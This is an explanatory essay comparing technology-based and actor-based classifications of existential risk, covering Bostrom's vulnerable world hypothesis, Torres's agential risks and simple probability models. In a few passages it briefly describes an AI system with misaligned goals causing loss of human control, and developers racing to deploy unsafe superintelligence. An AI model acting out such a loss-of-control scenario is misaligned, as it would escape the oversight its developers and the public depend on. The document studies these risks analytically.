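# Analysing existential risk by technology or by actor: the case for each and what each misses

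## Two ways to divide existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Large nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and hostile artificial intelligence are common examples. Many writers use a technology-specific framing, which groups these risks by the technology that would do the damage, so nuclear weapons are one topic and biotechnology is another. Others use an actor-specific framing, which starts from who would cause the damage and why. An actor here is any person, group, company, state or goal-pursuing AI system whose choices could cause a catastrophe.

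The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Existential Risks* (2002) graded risks by how many people they affect, how badly they affect each person, and how probable they are. A risk is existential if its outcome would be irreversible and affect all of humankind, either by annihilating intelligent life that originated on Earth or by acting to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would not qualify, because humanity could recover. Neither would a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, though it would be terrible for the cities attacked.

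The philosopher Toby Ord gave a shorter definition in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*) and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) point out in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that both definitions include not only extinction but also permanent stagnation, a collapse without recovery and a lasting dystopia.

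Both definitions concern outcomes. Torres (2016) states this explicitly in *Agential Risks*: existential risks are "defined by their consequences, not their probability or etiology [cause]". An asteroid, a war and a laboratory accident all qualify if the result is bad enough and permanent. How to sort the causes is a separate decision, which may reasonably vary with the purpose.

### Sorting by technology

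Ord (2020) groups existential risks under three headings. "Natural Risks" covers asteroids and comets, supervolcanic eruptions and stellar explosions. "Anthropogenic Risks" covers nuclear weapons, climate change and environmental damage. "Future Risks" covers pandemics, unaligned artificial intelligence (AI whose goals do not match human values) and dystopian scenarios, and has an entry for other risks. According to the review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ord attributes today's high level of risk to powerful technologies, including nuclear weapons, biotechnology and AI.

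Some entries on the list are not technologies. Climate change is a by-product of a whole economy, and "dystopian scenarios" describes an outcome. But none of the entries is a kind of person or organisation. Conflict between actors counts instead as what Ord calls a risk factor, a condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to, without being one itself. The usual example, which Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen repeat, is a war between great powers, which might push the countries involved to develop or use weapons of mass destruction.

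Bostrom's older list of sudden extinctions is organised similarly, with entries for nuclear war, a genetically engineered biological agent and a badly programmed superintelligence. But it lists nanotechnology twice, once for deliberate misuse and once for accidents. Bostrom separated them because engineers could make an accident with self-replicating machines very unlikely, for example by making the machines depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild, but someone who built the machines to kill would leave that safeguard out.

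For some purposes, what caused a hazard hardly matters. *No Place to Hide?* compares how well different places would withstand nuclear war, large volcanic eruptions, pandemics, cyberattacks and several other hazards. Geographic isolation and self-sufficiency in food are among the strengths that recur most often. A remote island that produces its own food has these strengths regardless of who started a war or why.

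### Sorting by actor

The actor-specific framing starts with who might cause a catastrophe, what they would want, and whether they would cause it deliberately or by mistake. Torres (2016) opened an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by asking who would destroy the world if the means were available, and included people who would do so accidentally.

In *Agential Risks*, an "agent" is anything that decides for itself how to act, whether it is made of flesh or silicon, and a "tool" is a technology that could serve an agent's purposes. "Terror" is harm the agent intends, and "error" is harm the agent does not intend. Torres expects that far more people could cause an existential disaster by accident than would cause one on purpose, so a list of actors has to include careful, well-meaning people as well as terrorists.

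In a later paper, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) widened the inquiry by asking who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe happened. This differs from asking who would want one, because a ministry or a company might bear most of the responsibility for a disaster that everyone who worked there had hoped to avoid.

Artificial intelligence can be classed as either a technology or an actor. Ord lists it among the dangerous technologies. Torres counts a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than people, as an agent because it would make its own decisions in pursuit of its own goals. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) distinguishes several kinds and levels of agency, and notes that AI development increasingly relies on systems with some degree of agency. An AI model is a tool when a terrorist asks it for help with a pathogen, but it would be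 an actor if its own goals led it to release the pathogen. In cases between these, the right label depends on how much the system decides for itself.

### Motive, incentive and capability

"Why would anyone do it?" is an ambiguous question, and the answers call for different remedies.

A motive is what an actor wants, such as wealth, power, revenge or the triumph of a doctrine. Torres gives the example of Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who had fought his town for years over zoning and owed it several thousand dollars in fines. In June 2004 he drove an armoured bulldozer through one building after another, then shot himself. Many people lose zoning disputes without turning to violence, so explaining the attack requires knowing something about Heemeyer himself.

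An incentive comes from an actor's situation and rewards the same action for almost anyone placed there. Bostrom discusses two evenly matched rivals with nanotechnological weapons, each of which would gain by striking first in a crisis. Milder leaders would have the same incentive. Such harm is hard to classify as either deliberate misuse or accident. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) makes this argument about AI's effect on nuclear deterrence and adds a third category, structural risk, which arises from how actors are placed towards one another, even if none of them intends harm or makes a mistake.

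Capability is what an actor can do with the technology, money and skill at hand. Bostrom's example is a group of Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice. They produced a modified mousepox virus with 100% mortality, which also killed half of the vaccinated mice. The researchers had the capability to make a very lethal virus but no wish to make one. Heemeyer had a strong grievance but limited capability, since his machine could move no faster than a slow jog.

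The technology-specific framing mostly covers capability, and the actor-specific framing adds motive. Both can miss incentives, because an analyst may accurately describe a weapon and the person who controls it but still overlook the situation that person is in.

### One event, sorted both ways

Suppose two countries are at war, and a military laboratory in one of them holds a modified virus. The virus gets out and spreads around the world. This could have happened in at least three ways.

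| How the virus got out | Technology label | Actor label |
|---|---|---|
| A worn air filter failed while the staff were working double shifts | Engineered pathogen | State, by mistake |
| Commanders ordered a release to stop an invasion | Engineered pathogen | State, by design, to win the war |
| A technician who wanted everyone dead carried out a vial | Engineered pathogen | Individual, by design, to kill everyone |

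The technology label is the same in every row. It gives the facts a doctor would need: the agent is biological, spreads from person to person, and might be stopped by a vaccine. It also indicates what equipment and skills the laboratory must have had. It leaves out the war, who owned the laboratory, and how the agent was released. A new filter would have prevented only the first outbreak.

The actor label includes those facts but omits others. If the commanders in the second row had used nuclear warheads, the label would be the same, although warheads do not multiply and no vaccine works against them. The label also depends on evidence that may be hard to get. Virologists can study a sample of the virus without anyone admitting to its release, but the government that released it has good reason to hide how it got out. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and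 Sandberg, 2020) notes that blame discourages people from creating risks but also encourages them to conceal what they have done.

The actor label "by mistake" correctly describes the worn filter, but it leaves out the war, which explains the double shifts, and fear of the enemy, which may explain why the virus was there at all. Bostrom similarly warns that the line between accident and intention can blur. Large nuclear arsenals on hair-trigger alert carry a risk of accidental war, and a state may deliberately make its own weapons risky so that its threats are more frightening.

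### Other divisions

Bostrom's main classification in 2002 was by outcome:

- In a *bang*, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, whether by accident or by a deliberate act.
- In a *crunch*, human life continues but can never develop into "posthumanity", his word for a society of people whom technology has greatly enhanced.
- A *shriek* is a future in which some posthumanity arrives, but only a very narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. A repressive world government could bring this about.
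- In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses nearly everything that people value.

One cause can fall into several of these classes. The wartime virus would be a bang if it killed everyone and a crunch if the survivors never rebuilt. Bostrom gives a faulty superintelligence as a possible cause of both a bang and a shriek.

Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, call sorting risks by primary cause the "etiological approach". This need not mean sorting by technology. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, has three main sections, on risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts. The last two divide human causes by intention. Beard and Torres also describe a more recent group of researchers who reject classification by a single direct cause and study how a hazard combines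 with weaknesses in the systems people depend on.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues instead ask at what stage people could stop a catastrophe. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention keeps the catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. A risk must get through all three, so they write its probability of causing extinction as a product:

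p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention, g is the probability that it then becomes a global catastrophe, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. With invented values of 10%, 20% and 5%, the product is one in a thousand, and halving any one factor halves it. Equal cuts in percentage points have unequal effects. Taking two points off e lowers the product by 40%, while taking two points off g lowers it by only 10%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should compare how many times they can halve each factor, and that a large enough budget should usually be split among all three layers.

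Their treatment of prevention comes close to an actor-specific framing. It sorts risks by how many people it takes to cause them, and by whether those people foresee or intend the harm:

| | Harm unforeseen | Harm foreseen, not intended | Harm intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people | Unseen risk | Accident risk | Malicious risk |
| Many people | Latent risk | Commons risk | Conflict risk |

The line between few and many lies somewhere around a hundred thousand or a million people. The grid excludes natural risks, which nobody causes. An engineered pathogen that escapes from an experiment despite precautions is an accident risk, and war is a conflict risk. Even in war, on this account, most participants cause harm as a means to something else, so intended harm does not imply a wish for destruction.

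They apply the scheme to two nuclear wars. In the first, a faulty warning system leads a country to launch what turns out to be a first strike, and humanity dies out in the nuclear winter that follows. In the second, a conventional war escalates, civilisation never recovers, and some later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided kills the survivors. A technology-specific list would have one entry for both. Under prevention, the first war is an accident, which calls for fail-safe systems, and the second is a conflict, which calls for international cooperation. At the response stage, the two wars fall into the same class because in both, nuclear weapons let a few decisions do enormous damage in one step.

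In this scheme, facts about actors therefore matter most before the catastrophe begins, and facts about the physical process matter more afterwards. But prevention does not always require knowing what the actor intends. In the third version of the laboratory story, the employer might never have discovered that the technician wanted to kill everyone, but could still have required two people to open the freezer together. The division that explains more of how a catastrophe would come about may not be the one that gives people more to act on.

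## Arguments for starting from the technology

The rule that two people must open the freezer together would work even if nobody knew what the technician wanted. Much of the case for starting from the technology depends on the hope that similar controls exist for other dangers.

The most developed version of that case draws on Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which is about what future inventions could do to civilisation. Bostrom asked whether changing people's motives could protect the world from a dangerous invention, and concluded that this would usually give only very partial protection. He did not write the paper to compare ways of classifying risk.

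### The urn of inventions

Bostrom imagines invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. Once a technology has been invented, people cannot un-invent it.

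In his main example, Bostrom supposes that a nuclear bomb could be made from some glass, a metal object and a battery. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very difficult to produce, but physicists did not yet know this when Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. If the simple materials had been enough, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too, and no government could have removed glass and metal from ordinary life. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

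The real and imagined histories start with the same people, who have the same motives. In the real one, nine states have nuclear weapons and nobody has used one in war since 1945. In the imagined one, cities lie in ruins because of a difference in physics. This is good evidence that technology can decide the outcome by itself. It does not show that motives matter less than technology, since holding the weapons fixed and varying the people would show that motives can decide the outcome too.

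*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) gives some reasons to think that the real world's protection against easily built nuclear weapons is narrow. The energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as wholesale electricity, so nuclear weapons are expensive for other reasons. The American weapons designer Ted Taylor said that to make a crude bomb, someone with plutonium would need little else that was hard to get. Plutonium is therefore a chokepoint, a scarce material that every builder of such a bomb needs and that governments can control. Guards at a plutonium store keep out both extortionists and nihilists without having to tell them apart.

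Bostrom's hypothesis is about what happens when no such chokepoint exists. He proposes that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
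- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where states see their vital security interests at stake.
- A large number of actors have a wide range of recognisably human motives. Many want money, power, status or comfort. A few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves, and Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual".

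Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is well short of an existential catastrophe. He mentions an existential version of the hypothesis, but uses the lower threshold because losses on this scale might already justify drastic precautions. Fewer technologies would meet the existential standard, so his argument should cover fewer cases when applied to human extinction.

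Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation could survive by leaving the semi-anarchic condition in time. The picture of an urn can also overstate his claim by making disaster seem certain, because someone who keeps drawing will eventually take out every ball.

How dangerous a technology is, the colour of its ball in Bostrom's urn, can also depend on the world around it. Nielsen points out that whether a molecule can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can respond to it. He offers a rough opposite of Bostrom's view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He treats the two hypotheses as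 ends of a continuum, and nobody yet knows where on it the real world lies.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make civilisation vulnerable:

| Type | Bostrom's illustration | Who acts | Why they act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups in the apocalyptic residual | Unusual motives |
| 2a | "Safe first strike" | A few powerful actors, usually states | Strong incentives to use a devastating capability |
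| 2b | "Worse global warming" | A great many ordinary people and firms | Incentives to do something slightly damaging |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets" | Normally responsible people | They expect a benefit and do not know of the danger |

The danger in type 1 depends on how destructive a technology is and how easy it is to use. One ruined city does not end civilisation, but if anyone could build a bomb, hundreds of people acting separately might ruin hundreds of cities. A technology that is fairly hard to use could also end civilisation if one success is enough. Bostrom compares two projects, each taking a semi-skilled team of five people a year. If the product is one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions after a single release, he expects someone would probably destroy civilisation within a few years.

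By the mid-1960s each superpower could expect to be able to retaliate after a surprise attack, because enough of its weapons would survive, especially those on submarines. In his type 2a example, Bostrom imagines that submarines had instead been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. The side that struck first would then have survived relatively unharmed, or might have believed that it would, and fear alone could have started a war.

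For type 2b, Bostrom imagines greenhouse gases warming the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. No single driver or factory owner could cause such a disaster, and it could happen without any of them intending it.

Type 0 covers catastrophes caused by bad luck. Before the first atomic test, in 1945, American scientists calculated whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. In 1954, scientists on the same weapons programme expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. If the atmosphere had been flammable and the 1945 calculation had contained a similar error, the first test would have ended life on Earth by accident. In Bostrom's title example, which is a still more remote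 possibility, a physics experiment produces strangelets that convert the whole planet into an exotic form of matter.

Bostrom sorts dangers into these types partly by their actors, so one technology can fall under more than one type. Easy nukes and safe first strike both involve nuclear weapons, but he separates them because rare motives drive the first and common incentives drive the second. Even the line between types 0 and 2a depends on the actors. Suppose the physicists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years of study to settle the matter. If they had gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first, Bostrom would call the result type 2a, because rivalry had led them to take the risk. He suggests that competing developers of superintelligent AI could face the same choice, between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone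 less careful.

### Changing what people want

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing the range of human motives, building extremely effective policing, and building effective global governance. He calls changing motives "preference modification", and his view of it depends on the type of vulnerability.

Bostrom is most pessimistic about type 1. Some technologies of this type would require only one willing person anywhere in the world, so persuading all but one member of the apocalyptic residual would achieve nothing. Others would require several hundred, perhaps one for each major city, but he considers that a very low threshold. He expects that, however immoral or self-defeating an act is, some small fraction of humanity would choose it out of hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity. He finds it plausible that more than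 one person in a million belongs to the residual and would not respond to threats of punishment, which means more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. He doubts that anything short of re-engineering human nature worldwide could reduce their number enough.

He makes an exception for the first years of a technology. If only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can use it, screening job applicants more closely could noticeably reduce the risk. Others could use the time gained to prepare defences before the technology became easy enough for everyone to use.

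Bostrom thinks that changing preferences could be very helpful for type 2a, because only a few states or other powerful actors have the capability. A safe first strike would be much less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He thinks such a change would be difficult, but less difficult than persuading almost everyone in the apocalyptic residual. This is a large exception to his general pessimism, since only a few governments now have nuclear weapons.

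Bostrom illustrates type 2b with a simple model in which almost everyone can take an action that saves them a fraction X of their annual income, but civilisation collapses if half the world's population takes it. Hardly anyone would do so for nothing, but more people would as X rose. Bostrom suspects that a saving of less than 1% of income might be enough to tempt half the population, which would be consistent with how little most people give to global charities. He adds that people might sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to do good.

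Suppose a dramatic increase in altruism doubles that threshold, from 1% to 2% of income. The change prevents disaster only if the action saves people between 1% and 2% of their income. If it saves them less, civilisation was already safe, and if it saves them more, too many people still take the action. Bostrom calls this a relatively narrow band. One way to estimate how narrow is to suppose that the possible savings range from 0.1% to 100% of income, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About one case in ten would then fall within the band.

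These calculations cover only direct effects. In a note, Bostrom acknowledges that if many people became slightly more benevolent, society might become more cooperative and more willing to support strong institutions. That could matter even if nobody in the residual changed their mind.

### What halving the residual would do

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would remove perhaps 5% or 10% of type 1 risk. Nobody knows how destructive a black-ball technology would be, so he suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely. If a technology let an average person kill at least a million people, the number they could kill might be about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive.

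Bostrom gives no formula, but the following reconstruction produces his figures. Let R be the number of people who are both willing and able to use the technology for mass killing. Let N be the number of such people it would take to devastate civilisation, so that devastation follows if R is at least as large as N. Suppose that N lies between 1 and 10^k, where k is the number of orders of magnitude, and that every order of magnitude is equally likely. For any R in that range, the probability of devastation is

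P = log₁₀(R) / k

Halving R subtracts log₁₀(2), about 0.30, from the top of the fraction, so the probability falls by 0.30/k. That is 10 percentage points if k is 3 and 5 if k is 6. Bostrom's list, from a million deaths to everyone, spans about four orders of magnitude, so k is about 4 and the probability falls by about 7.5 points.

A fall in percentage points is not the same as a share of the risk, and Bostrom's estimate is of a share. With k = 6, the two compare as follows:

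| Willing and able people | Probability before halving | Probability after halving | Fall in points | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 95% | 5 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 45% | 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 17% | 12% | 5 | 30% |

On this reconstruction, if halving the number of people willing and able to attack would remove 5% to 10% of the risk, there are between a thousand and a million such people. If there were only ten, halving their number would remove almost a third of the risk.

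The formula fails when there are more attackers than even the weakest technology would require to reach Bostrom's 15% threshold, which is about 1.2 billion deaths. If each attacker can kill at least a million people, 1,200 attackers are always enough, so reducing their number from 8,000 to 4,000 does not lower the probability at all.

It also fails when willing and able people are so rare that there may be none. Suppose one attacker is enough, and such people appear independently at an average rate of one every hundred years. The chance that at least one appears in a given decade is 9.5%. Halving the average rate cuts that chance nearly in half, to 4.9%. If on average five appeared every decade, halving the rate would lower the chance only from 99.3% to 91.8%. Bostrom's pessimism therefore fits a technology that thousands of people can already use much better than one that few can use, and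 he thinks screening laboratory staff would help while the capability is rare.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) applies similar reasoning to advanced AI. It describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of human control. Misalignment or a malfunction would then trigger that loss. The paper argues that only a small minority of pathways stay safe for as long as such a system is in use. As with Bostrom's type 1, the conclusion depends on how often triggers occur. If they were very rare, halving their frequency would remove nearly half the risk, and work on the AI's goals would be worth about as much as limits on its access.

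R counts people who are both willing and able, so halving the number who are able has the same effect as halving the number who are willing. Controlling technology is therefore better than changing motives only if it can make a much larger difference. With k = 6, cutting R from 10,000 to 10 would lower the probability by 50 percentage points. Controlling plutonium may achieve a reduction in R on that scale, because almost nobody can make a nuclear bomb without it. Nobody knows how to change the minds of 999 out of every 1,000 would-be mass murderers. The technology-first argument therefore depends on there being a chokepoint. If a nuclear bomb could be made from glass, metal and batteries, governments would have no more hope of restricting access than of changing motives.

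Bostrom accepts that limiting access to materials works well against some threats and is useless against others, and he thinks restrictions on technology have only limited promise as general protection. For type 1, his general remedy is surveillance close enough to catch anyone who begins preparing an attack. As an illustration, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which software monitors and officers check. For type 2a, his remedy is global governance strong enough to stop states from using the technology destructively, and type 2b might need both. These measures would control what actors do and could deal with many technologies. Bostrom warns that they could also help despots stay in power, and he gives no verdict on whether they would be desirable overall. His paper supports scepticism about changing motives more strongly than it supports organising prevention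 around particular technologies.

### Old motives and new tools

Even Torres (2016), a leading advocate of studying actors, observes in *Who would destroy the world?* that humans have changed little in the past 30,000 years and will probably not evolve new traits in the coming decades, while the available technologies have changed dramatically. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that for most of humanity's 200,000 years, the main threats to its survival were natural ones such as asteroids. In his view, the risks that people posed to themselves exceeded the natural ones only with the atomic bomb. If human motives stayed roughly the same while the danger rose, new technologies must account for most of the rise.

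This is a good explanation of why the risk has risen, but it does not establish how much of today's risk would disappear if different people controlled the weapons. People's goals can also change even if human nature does not, since a political or religious movement can win millions of followers within a lifetime.

Bostrom partly avoids this difficulty by defining technology to include ideologies, institutional designs and ideas as well as machines. A new doctrine of mass murder could therefore count as a black ball. This broad definition makes his hypothesis more general but less useful as a reason to study devices before doctrines, since both count as technology.

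New technology may also change who would attempt an attack, which would make past attackers a poor guide to future ones. Torres argues that some people would become dangerous only once weapons capable of destroying the world were widely available, and gives the example of negative utilitarians, who believe that morality requires minimizing total suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that this view seems to recommend killing everyone painlessly, since the dead do not suffer. Someone who accepted that conclusion would have little use for an ordinary bomb, which would cause suffering and leave most people alive. Torres expects such a person to prefer a weapon with a high chance of killing everybody. The absence of past attacks by people with this belief is therefore only weak evidence that they won't attack in the future.

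The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Biology's Tectonic Shifts and Novel Risks* similarly warns that analysts of biological weapons usually rely on data about past incidents and case studies of terrorists and state weapons programmes, and that this evidence may not reflect radical changes in biotechnology. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, but that death toll is a poor guide to what a more capable attacker could do with newer methods.

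However, Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that successful biological attacks are exceedingly rare, and quotes the researcher David Manheim, who thinks people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. Easier biology should lead to more attacks if they are rare because biological weapons are hard to make, but it would make less difference if they are rare because very few people want mass death. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to study people who had the means and did not attack, as well as people who tried and failed, rather than only count past attacks.

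The argument from new technology also gives analysts a reason to study actors. If a new weapon brings new kinds of attacker, anyone preparing for the weapon needs to know who those attackers might be.

### Targeted and broad work

Beckstead (2013), in *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, drew a related contrast between targeted efforts to meet particular pivotal challenges and broad efforts to increase humanity's capacity to deal with many possible challenges. The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* gives promoting peace as an example of a broad intervention, because it could reduce existential risk in countless ways, each through a long series of events. Its example of a narrow intervention is handing out bed nets, which saves lives in one way and in a few steps, as people hang up the nets and mosquitoes no longer bite them.

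Targeted work is easier to specify and check. In the interview *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (Wiblin, 2017), Beckstead, then helping to direct grants at Open Philanthropy, thought it "a lot fuzzier" what anyone should do to improve the values and judgement of people who will make crucial decisions. He found the case for preventing a global catastrophe more robust and straightforward, and had become less sceptical of targeted work over time. A contributor to the online debate *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* similarly wrote that biosecurity and AI safety may offer clear leverage points, whereas improving the long-term future in general is "a vast and nebulous goal".

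History seems to favour broad work. Beckstead asks what someone in 1500 should have done after reading a novel about telephones and deciding that future people ought to have them. Sketching possible telephones would have been pointless, but becoming a teacher or defending science against its political and religious opponents might have helped. The writer Gwern Branwen, quoted on the EA Forum, imagines an Englishman of the same period who tries to save humanity by devoting his life to research on the Devil and the Apocalypse. He would have done more good by contributing to economic growth or science.

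According to the EA Forum, Ord replies that comparisons with earlier centuries may mislead. Most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since about the mid-20th century, so targeted work can address specific risks that it could not have addressed in 1500. He adds that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work, which should make additional targeted work more valuable even to people who disagree about the relative merits of the two.

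Ord's reply is persuasive about existing technologies but less so about future ones, because experts can fail to recognise a dangerous technology even when it is close. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and was chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War. Speaking as an expert in explosives, Leahy said that the atomic bomb would never go off.

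In these passages, neither Beckstead nor Ord chooses between technologies and actors. The argument that targeted work is more tractable, so people should start from the technology, is a reconstruction. Its second step is weak because being specific is an advantage in either framing. Work on actors can be targeted, such as screening applicants to a particular kind of laboratory, and work on technology can be broad, such as funding scientific research in general.

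A list of targets can also have gaps. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's policy & research recommendations* notes that the recommendations at the end of *The Precipice* include none specifically about what Ord calls "other anthropogenic risks". These include dystopian scenarios, which have no single technology for regulators to control, but they also include nanotechnology, so a focus on technologies cannot fully explain the omission.

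### Differential technological development

Even if motives stay the same and inventors keep inventing, people can still try to influence the order in which inventions arrive. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up technologies that protect against such risks.

The policy can work even if people will eventually develop everything that is possible. A vaccine that arrives a year before an engineered virus could save far more lives than one a year after it. If the protective technology cannot come first, developing it sooner still reduces the time people are unprotected. Delaying a dangerous technology can also help if societies are gradually getting better at managing such inventions.

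Bostrom thinks some applications are fairly obvious. He advises researchers not to work on biological weapons, or on using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make weapons-grade material easier to produce. He also discourages forms of geoengineering that would let an individual drastically alter the Earth's climate. He suggests thinking twice before speeding up technologies such as DNA synthesis machines, which could make dangerous work easier. For protection, he favours better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better ways to detect secret weapons programmes.

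Scientists sometimes argue that if they do not develop something, somebody else will. Bostrom answers that a scientist whose work makes no difference to when a discovery happens is wasting time and money, and so should stop. If the work does make a difference, even a one-month delay could matter when a technology poses a substantial risk every month until defences are ready.

People can choose which research to slow down only if they have some idea of what it will produce, and in Bostrom's original urn metaphor they have none. He therefore suggests that the balls might have textures that give clues to their colours, and that elastic bands might join some of them, so that pulling out one drags others along. The clues will sometimes be wrong, and one technology may lead to both a cure and a weapon. Bostrom also accepts that if attack remains easier than defence even when both technologies are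 fully mature, inventing the defence first protects people only temporarily.

A policy also needs people to carry it out, and Bostrom addresses his advice to researchers, funders, entrepreneurs, regulators and legislators who care altruistically about the long-term future. Nielsen objects that collective safety should not depend purely on altruism. Many kinds of safety benefit everyone, including people who have not paid for them, so markets supply too little. He suggests looking for new ways to finance protective work and taxing technologies that harm third parties, perhaps with an "AI danger tax" modelled on a carbon tax. To set such a tax at the right level, a government would need to estimate the technology's likely harm and how much its developers stand to gain.

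## Arguments for starting from the actor

How much harm a new technology is likely to do depends partly on who will use it. Torres based the main argument for the actor-specific framing on this point in 2016. An engineered pandemic needs engineers, and a nuclear launch needs somebody to launch the missile. Torres calls the pairing of an actor with a technology an "agent-tool coupling", and argues that a dangerous technology can do damage only when it is paired with an actor in this way. A researcher who studies only the technology therefore misses the actor's part in causing the harm.

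By then researchers had described the technologies in detail, but they mostly mentioned the people who might use them in passing, as "psychopaths", "terrorists" or "malevolent governments". Torres found this about as useful as a warning that some unspecified future technology might annihilate humanity. When the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) announced the paper, it compared the problem to facing a gunman, whose instability and possible reasons for shooting matter as much as his gun.

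In an earlier IEET essay, *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, Torres applied the argument to estimates of existential risk. The astronomer Martin Rees and Nick Bostrom had both estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe, concentrating on dangerous technologies. Torres objected that nobody could make such an estimate accurately without a clear account of the agents. This is a fair demand of anyone who builds an estimate from its parts, because a probability of misuse depends on assumptions about who might misuse the technology. It does not show that the published figures were wrong, since someone who gives an overall figure may already have allowed for how people tend to behave without listing types of people.

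The argument also covers only some risks. Torres applies it to technologies that people can use for good or ill, and classes climate change and species loss separately, as accidental by-products of industry. The argument doesn't cover asteroid impacts or volcanic eruptions either, because no agent causes them.

### Two worlds

Torres illustrates the argument with two imaginary worlds. World A has many kinds of weapon that could destroy it, and nearly everyone can get them. World B has only one such weapon, and only a quarter of the population has access to it. World B is safer if judged by its weapons alone, but Torres concludes that it is riskier because its people are psychopaths, while those in world A are peaceniks.

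Some invented numbers show what this conclusion depends on. Suppose each world has 1,000 inhabitants, and one use of a weapon is enough to destroy it. Let n be the number of people with access, d the chance that any one of them uses a weapon deliberately in a given decade, and a the chance that any one of them sets it off by accident. If people act independently, the chance of destruction within a decade is

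P = 1 − (1 − d − a)ⁿ

Let d be one in 100,000 for the peaceniks and one in 100 for the psychopaths. The result then depends on how often people make mistakes:

| Chance of an accident, per person per decade | World A: 1,000 peaceable people with access | World B: 250 violent people with access |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 64% | 94% |
| 1% | Over 99.9% | 99% |

If nobody makes mistakes, the difference in character matters far more than the difference in access. But if the accident rate is above about one in 300, the peaceful world is more dangerous, because four times as many people there can make the fatal mistake.

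The example changes both the people and the weapons, making one more dangerous and the other less. It shows that differences in character can outweigh differences in access to weapons, but not how often this happens in reality.

### Error and terror

Torres accepts that accidents may be the main danger in a peaceful world. This is partly why Torres distinguishes intended harm (terror) from unintended harm (error), either of which could end in extinction.

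Torres illustrates the danger of error with an imagined planet of 10 billion people, only 500 of whom can press a button that destroys everything. If each of the 500 has a 1% chance of pressing it by accident in any decade, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%.

The 1% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. To keep the total risk below 10% a decade, each of the 500 would need an accident rate below about one in 4,700. The example still allows a useful comparison with malice. At the low end of what Bostrom finds plausible, one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If the 500 were a random sample, they would have only about a 0.05% chance of including such a person. With so few people able to press the button, accidents would be the greater danger, unless would-be destroyers made a special effort to join the 500.

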